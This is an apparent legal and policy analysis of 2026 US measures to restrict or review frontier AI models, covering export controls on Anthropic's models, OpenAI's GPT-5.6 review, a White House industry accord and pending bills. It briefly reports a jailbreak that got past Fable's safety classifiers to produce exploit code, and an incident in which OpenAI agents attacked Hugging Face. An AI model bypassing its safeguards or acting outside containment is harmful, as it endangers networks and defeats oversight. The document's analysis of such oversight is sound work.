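| IEEPA | Yes, about foreign transactions | No express power | Yes, for transactions with a foreign interest | Yes, for the same transactions | Yes, for breaking an order |
| Procurement | Yes, if the contract requires it | Yes, if the contract requires it | No, but agencies can set conditions for buying | Only the government's own use | Loss of contracts |
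| CISA directives | From federal civilian agencies only | On those agencies' systems only | No | Only those agencies' use | No power over developers |
| FTC Act | Yes, through section 6(b) orders | No express power | No | Possibly, after proving a violation | Mainly for breaking an earlier order |
| Export controls | Yes, about exports | No general power | Yes, for exports and some foreign access | Yes, for exports and some foreign access | Yes |

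## Using export controls to stop a model's release

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge reach foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the department applied this law to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched both off worldwide for more than two weeks. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and no court has ruled on whether the law allows this use.

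### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. It made Fable available to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block harmful-looking requests). It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying this jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to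 fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) also said the administration had first asked for a pause.

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and claimed that other models could find the same flaws. When it later tested this claim, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found them. All eight models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but the tests are specific enough for the government to repeat.

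They don't fully answer the government's concern, however. Fable had Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards, so a broader jailbreak could have exposed much more than the Amazon researchers did. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic itself thought somebody probably would eventually.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

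Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It required an individual licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. A re-export sends an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within one foreign country. The requirement also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

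Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A wilful violation of the export statute can bring up to 20 years in prison. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

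The government thus got a shutdown inside the United States without needing a law that let it order one. It might not get the same result again, because a developer that had already verified its users' nationality or residence status could cut off foreign users and keep serving Americans.

### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. He first exempted Mythos 5, on 26 June, for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 US institutions were approved, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained subject to the controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios'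 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

The model with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. This makes sense if officials mainly cared about who was using it. A company can also apply a list of organisations much more easily than it can check each user's nationality.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that an item will reach a forbidden user (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned to the public on 1 July. According to Riegler and colleagues, the conditions were that Anthropic detect security risks, collaborate on standards and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models, and their safeguards, when those models advance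 the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and those requests went to an older model instead. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for an emergency shutdown looks weaker, although officials may not have had that assessment on 12 June.

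### From the 2018 Act to a private letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. An item may need a licence because BIS has put it on a public control list, or because the exporter knows it is going to a forbidden user or for a forbidden use.

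BIS can also privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, using an "is informed" letter that takes effect without a public rule or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The Anthropic letter was far broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

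Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a January 2021 regulation on foreign military intelligence, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under it, BIS may require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", so a licence requirement under this rule is close to a ban.

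Mayer Brown says the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using this regulation to require licences for every country. A control on all foreign access is also hard to describe as a control on "specific exports". Commerce could reply that Chinese or Russian spies can open accounts from anywhere, so a ban covering only China and Russia would be easy to evade. That security argument is reasonable, but it would also justify a worldwide ban on almost any online product that spies might want.

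The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The section is not limited to particular countries, which makes it a better basis for a worldwide rule. But it applies only to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the directive had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce would therefore have to show that an earlier process had identified the technology in these models.

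### Deemed exports

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner who is in the United States has exported it to the foreigner's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, a company in California that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa has exported them to India. The rule exempts permanent residents and certain protected individuals, such as refugees.

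The rule depends on the meaning of "release", which *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* defines as an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology, if the weights are controlled. An ordinary user receives only answers and, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The paper also cites BIS's 2016 statement that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

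Commerce might answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of doing. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this argument with the treatment of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule expressly excludes object code, even though an expert can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from it.

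That comparison works for foreign users inside the United States but is weaker for users abroad, because the ordinary definition of an export covers any transmission out of the country and has no such exclusion. Even for those users, Commerce would have to explain what controlled item left the country when the weights stayed on the provider's servers.

### Weights, answers and remote access

Commerce could try to control three different things, and the law supports some of these controls much better than others.

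| What Commerce controls | Whom the control affects | Fit with existing export law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Foreigners who receive or work with a copy | Good |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who receive dangerous technical information | Arguable, if Commerce names the controlled item that the information helps to make or use |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | Poor under BIS's past guidance |

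Rozenshtein considers model weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would mainly affect developers' foreign employees, including researchers whom a company might need to repair the model's safeguards. It would not affect ordinary users, because they never receive the weights.

An export control on a model's answers would rely on the definition of "technology", which includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Working attack code might qualify. Lutnick's letter did not name any controlled item, and it restricted the whole model, including answers unrelated to hacking. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce could justify such a broad ban only as a precaution, because Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to hold back the dangerous answers. The legal argument would then depend on how serious the jailbreak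 was, which is disputed.

Controls on access conflict with BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found these opinions still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, but the bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein see the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power to control remote access.

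Commerce faces a further problem because the regulations generally exclude published technology and software. Once a developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download, they are largely beyond export controls. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed the exclusion too. If giving users access to Fable counted as releasing the model, Anthropic had arguably released it to the general public, which looks like publication. If access did not count as a release, there was no deemed export. Commerce could respond that customers never got a copy they could pass on. The publication argument would also not help with Mythos, which Anthropic had made available only to selected partners.

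### The 2025 rule on model weights

BIS had once planned to control weights through a public rule. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule (King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025)). Besides restricting chips, the rule added the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the control list, except for open-weight models. Exporting the controlled weights to any destination required a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could export them without one unless the destination was under an arms embargo (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*).

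In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. The rule was in some ways much milder than the 2026 directive. It did not cover ordinary users' access, and its exception would have let a company like Anthropic send weights to many countries without a licence. Developers could calculate from its text whether their models crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic learned of the 2026 controls from a letter three days after it launched its model.

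### Limits on court review

A company that objects to a federal agency's order can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. With a few exceptions, section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export decisions from the Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. BIS therefore did not have to seek comments before it wrote to Anthropic, and a court could not apply the usual test of whether the decision was reasonable.

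A company can still argue only that an order violates the Constitution or that officials acted entirely outside their statutory authority. The second claim is hard to win because the Supreme Court, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), limited it to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific statutory prohibition. A plausible disagreement over the meaning of "release" might not meet that standard.

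Even the *Loper Bright* ruling against deference to agencies may help a developer less than usual. The Supreme Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act's section on judicial review, which does not apply here, so government lawyers could argue that Commerce's reading of the export statute still deserves some deference.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It sued over the directive in Washington on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after access returned. The case shows how a short ban can harm a company immediately and still avoid review, because the government can lift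 the order before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

### The government's case and its critics

The best argument for the directive is that it was fast. Officials believed that a model that was exceptionally good at hacking was on sale to the public with defective safeguards, and that its developer had refused to withdraw it. Congress had given them no other obvious way to act within days. Sacks called the controls a reluctant last resort. The official who spoke to Axios said the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks.

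Semafor also reported a concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern fits the regulation on foreign military intelligence much better than the jailbreak does, because it is about who might obtain the model. It could have justified a licence requirement for those partners, but it doesn't explain why Lutnick also restricted Fable and access by Anthropic's own employees.

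Critics focus on the lack of a standard. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same test to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, but he referred questions about the technical assessment to CAISI. These facts do not prove retaliation, but Commerce published no reasons that outsiders could use to check its explanation.

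Several critics accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a model. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants any such restriction to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Rasser (2026) objects in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had no proportionate remedies. The exemptions of 26 June suggest that Commerce could have been more precise even with the tool it had, by exempting Anthropic's employees and the operators of critical infrastructure in the first letter.

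The shutdown harmed security as well as business. Defenders also lost access to the models, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls encourage buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones. If they switch to open-weight models, the US government can no longer rely on a developer to monitor or cut off dangerous users.

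Export controls also leave much of the danger unaddressed. They do not stop an American criminal from using a model in the United States, and they set no standards for containment, so they would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Kessler nevertheless told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if companies did not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

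Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable approach under the existing regulations. Once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish them in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Every developer could then see the threshold and prepare for it. However, a public entry would not resolve the dispute over remote access, so Commerce would have a much stronger legal basis for controlling the weights than for controlling ordinary use.

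## Reviewing models before release by agreement

A government without the power to require a review can still ask a developer to agree to one. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets up a process for such requests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an improvised version of it in June and July 2026. The White House says participation is voluntary. Critics call the process de facto licensing because the government had just used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

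### What section 3 provides

The order gave the Treasury, defense and homeland security secretaries 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. The NSA director uses the benchmarking process to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Officials had to design the framework with AI developers.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Developers had good reason to want the shorter period because rivals catch up quickly.

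The order makes this access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against leaks or theft by insiders. It does not specify whether "access" means an account on the developer's servers or a copy of the weights. A copy would let officials test more freely, but it would also create a second place from which the weights could be stolen.

The developer and the government can also choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers get the model. Section 2 of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Early access is worth money, though, and the order has no rule for settling disagreements over who should get it.

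Section 3 also does not set a pass mark, require officials to report a result or specify what happens if they find a danger. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the section has no rule on the time between that release and the public release. This is consistent with section 3(c), which provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence. An official who finds a danger during the review has to persuade the developer or find a power in another law.

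The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. More than two months later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters particularly to Britain, because AISI tests American models. Several senators have also written to the administration for information.

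### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models on 12 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

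OpenAI's own results partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical" for cyber risk.

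On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview instead of the general release it had planned. Quartz (2026) puts the number of partners at roughly 20. Accounts of who chose them differ. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company says it sent names and the government gave feedback. But according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, Altman told his staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", which sounds like a veto. Altman may have been franker with employees than with the public, although it also suited him to blame the government for a delay.

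CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Altman said afterwards that the company had made "many changes" but gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*), so outsiders cannot judge whether the review made the models safer.

Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI said that the government's leaders had given it a green light. A White House official denied this, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, nevertheless calls GPT-5.6 the first American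 frontier model cleared through a federal review.

The process did not follow the order closely. Officials had their main effect between the partner release and the public release, a period that section 3 does not cover. The Commerce Department did the testing, although the order puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models qualify. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while the government wrote the framework. It did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

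The review also missed a serious problem at OpenAI. Days after the company released GPT-5.6, Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents, some of which were copies of Sol. OpenAI learned only later that its agents were responsible, so it could not have told the reviewers. Reviewers who test only the model a company wants to sell will not learn how the company contains its own experiments.

Altman expected the review of OpenAI's next model to go "much smoother". More capable models have followed since August, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did rate "Critical". Because the framework is secret, outsiders know only what developers choose to disclose about these later reviews. They have no published rules for checking which models the NSA should have designated, how long officials should have had them, or what changes officials could request. The GPT-5.6 review therefore remains the best public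 evidence of how review by agreement works, even though it came before the framework.

### The argument over licensing

In his analysis for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system. He argues that the steps together amount to one, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks the export directive works as a standing threat, since a company that has seen it used on a competitor will feel pressure to comply without receiving one itself.

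The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, describing the order as a preapproval system presented as voluntary testing. Its main complaint is that nobody knew what a developer had to do to satisfy the government, and that the administration itself did not seem to know which safeguards would make it comfortable with widely releasing a model as capable as Mythos.

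Conner worries most about abuse. With no public rules, he writes, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. This hypothetical shows that choosing partners is a separate power from judging safety, and that an official could misuse it even if every technical assessment were sound.

However, the companies agreed, and officials invoked no law. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any rule in the order, while Anthropic had faced the threat of criminal penalties. OpenAI was already working with officials before the directive to Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation. It also had commercial reasons to cooperate. Altman said that a company seeking broad access for a powerful model needs to be confident in its safety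 claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

Another OpenAI release complicates both accounts. On 22 June, four days before the preview, the company updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that rivals Mythos. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), the update met little political resistance. If every model that capable needed permission, officials should have stopped this one too. They may have been less worried because OpenAI intended it for security companies and researchers. But no published rule makes that distinction, so the case also supports the Foundation's complaint that developers cannot tell what the government wants.

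### Telling a request from a licence

Whether a review is voluntary depends mainly on what happens to a developer that refuses it. Some evidence suggests that developers are penalised for refusing. A US official attributed the export controls on Anthropic to its refusal to fix flaws in its models, according to a report in The Information that Digital Today summarises. Kessler's later warning to companies that bypass the voluntary process also suggests a penalty.

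Still, Anthropic had refused a request about a model that was already on sale and had a known jailbreak, which is different from declining a review. The White House also said in June that it had no plan to extend the controls to other companies. Conner's case would be much stronger if a developer declined to take part, released a model with no known fault and then received an export directive. If nothing happened to such a developer, the White House's position would be more convincing than Conner's.

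Licensing laws usually also provide for published criteria, written reasons, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. A review process can lack these protections and still be compulsory, in which case developers bear the burden of a licence without the usual safeguards.

| Feature | In an ordinary licensing law | In the GPT-5.6 review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for refusing | The law sets it out | None stated, but Anthropic's treatment served as a warning |
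| Criteria | The agency publishes them | None published |
| Reasons | The agency explains a refusal in writing | None published |
| Deadline | The agency has to decide by a fixed date | None announced; the limited preview lasted 13 days |
| Appeal | The applicant can go to a tribunal or court | No known route |

The White House's position makes an appeal harder because, if officials neither require nor grant permission, they have made no decision that a developer could ask a judge to overturn. Just Security anticipated this problem on 8 June, before either dispute, when it argued that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

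On balance, the GPT-5.6 review was closer to an approval than to a consultation. Officials influenced who got access, OpenAI changed the model at least partly in response to their concerns, and the company waited for their go-ahead before selling it widely. But the review was not a legal licence, and a developer willing to take the risk could have released its model anyway.

The administration could remove much of the uncertainty without Congress by publishing the unclassified part of the framework, putting its requests and reasons in writing, and limiting the time between partner access and public release. Altman asked for something similar when he said testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick". A right of appeal that courts would enforce is harder to create, because section 5 of the order gives developers no enforceable rights. Conner wants Congress to provide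 one, along with a power to override restrictions on a model. Several bills would make some form of review compulsory.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a different kind of agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which some reports list as xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The agreement covers how companies supervise themselves and does not make a release depend on a government test.

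Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to adopt controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough power to prevent unauthorised hacking. They also agreed to outside evaluations and to an independent board committee that reviews internal reports on the controls. These promises could cover models that a company uses only internally, which the order's 30-day review would miss.

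Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. The difficulty is real, but METR's work at OpenAI shows that outsiders can learn a lot in a short investigation if a company lets them in. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards a self-regulation standard but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues instead that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

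The accord had no dates at first. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force responsible for the accord, adopted its charter in mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the following schedule, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) takes from a White House statement.

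| Date | What each company has promised |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Create an in-house team to track how safe its models are |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

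Most of these dates are for setting things up. A company can meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, before the auditor has examined anything, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The board commitment is even weaker, since a company only has to "aim" to hold a meeting. The controls are meant to monitor "key areas" that the parties have not fully defined, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Each company could therefore write its January standards around a different list of risks.

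The value of an audit will depend on terms the schedule leaves open. An auditor hired under the accord could face limits like those OpenAI placed on METR's investigation, and might also hope for more work from the company that pays it. At a minimum, the auditor should be able to choose which records to examine and report directly to the board committee.

Internal teams have a different weakness in that managers can ignore them. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. The promise to give oversight staff enough power therefore matters more than the promise to form a team, but outsiders will find it harder to check.

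### What happens if a company misses a date

Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord carries no penalty for missing a deadline. Officials could publicly criticise a late company or ask the others to pressure it. They could also use existing powers, such as refusing to buy its models, but each power has its own legal conditions, and breaking a voluntary promise would not by itself satisfy them.

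If a company falsely claimed to have met a deadline, for example by announcing that it had hired an outside auditor, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive. A company that openly admitted it was late would probably face no legal consequences. Since the White House has published the dates, journalists and customers can at least ask each company in January who its auditor is. They may wait much longer to learn what the auditor found, because the schedule has no date for publishing results.

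## Writing a law to license or halt models

Congress could replace the improvised controls of 2026 with a statute that specifies who may stop a model, on what grounds and for how long. Several bills would do this. They differ most on whether a developer should need permission before it acts and whether government staff or private firms should examine the models.

| Bill | Approach | Status in early December 2026 |
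| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | Private verifiers, with emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary | Introduced on 23 July and sent to two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Private verifiers and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan has published it |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Senator Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
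| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators, binding safety standards and emergency orders | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency orders from the Homeland Security Secretary | House members unveiled it on 23 July |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors turned the draft's section on frontier models into a separate bill within seven weeks. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Jay Obernolte, the leading Republican, has not formally joined the revised version, although Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking.

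None of these bills is close to becoming law. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, so there is still time to change the texts.

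### Who regulates

The U.S. House of Representatives' July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, receive reports and license private verifiers. The three newer bills would also put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. This is convenient because CAISI is already there, but it leaves the regulator under a member of the president's cabinet. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and would have to consult them on emergency orders, but would have the final say.

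The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give the power to the Homeland Security Secretary, who would act through the director of CISA and consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. CISA knows more than CAISI about the networks an attack would hit but less about what models can do. An order on cyber grounds requires both kinds of knowledge, so whichever department issues it should first get a written assessment from the other.

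The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow". The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a modified model needs a new assessment. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous hacking models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

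A regulator also needs money and staff. In June the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put CAISI's funding at $15 million. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The July bill has no section on funding, but it would let the Under Secretary charge developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them.

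### Who tests

The July bill relies on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the government. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for measuring risk. Only "very large" developers have to hire one of these organisations. A developer is very large if it and its affiliates together have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

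The verifier would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the company and the government at the same time so the company could not keep a critical report from officials. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

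Verifiers would have a reason to be lenient, because the developer chooses which one to hire. The bill tries to offset this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected. A verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which gives verifiers a reason to put their concerns in writing.

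The bill also protects verifiers from all lawsuits over a catastrophe except those for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. If a catastrophic cyberattack caused only financial losses, the victims could not sue the verifier even for wilful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary, because few firms would accept liability for billions of dollars in damage. But this clause is so broad that the threat of losing their licence would have to be verifiers' main incentive to do their job properly.

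The SAFE AI draft would instead embed government evaluators inside AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports this idea when commenting on another proposal, which assumed that a new industry of private assessors would appear. The paper suggests that a government-run service could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

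The case for using government testers is stronger for cyber risks, because they can use classified attack methods and do not depend on the company for future business. But private firms can often offer higher pay, and several competing firms are less likely to all miss the same problems. Both kinds of tester can have accidents, as the incidents at Irregular and AISI showed, so both need to meet the same containment standard.

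In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (September 2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. Monitors who see daily work could notice an agent's message board or a strange alert that an assessor who visits twice a year would probably miss.

### What standard a model must meet

A tester's report has little effect unless the law defines what counts as safe enough. The July bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its "catastrophic risk", given the likelihood and size of each. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, help with a weapon that is not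 publicly available, or another listed type of conduct.

If a verifier expressed the standard in money, it would ask whether

B > p × H

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do. Suppose a model is likely to bring $1 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $40 billion. If the probability is 1 per cent, the expected harm is $400 million and the model passes. If it is 5 per cent, the expected harm is $2 billion and the model fails. Benchmarks and cyber ranges measure what a model can do and give no reliable way to tell these two probabilities apart, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if its customers get the benefits and other people suffer the harm.

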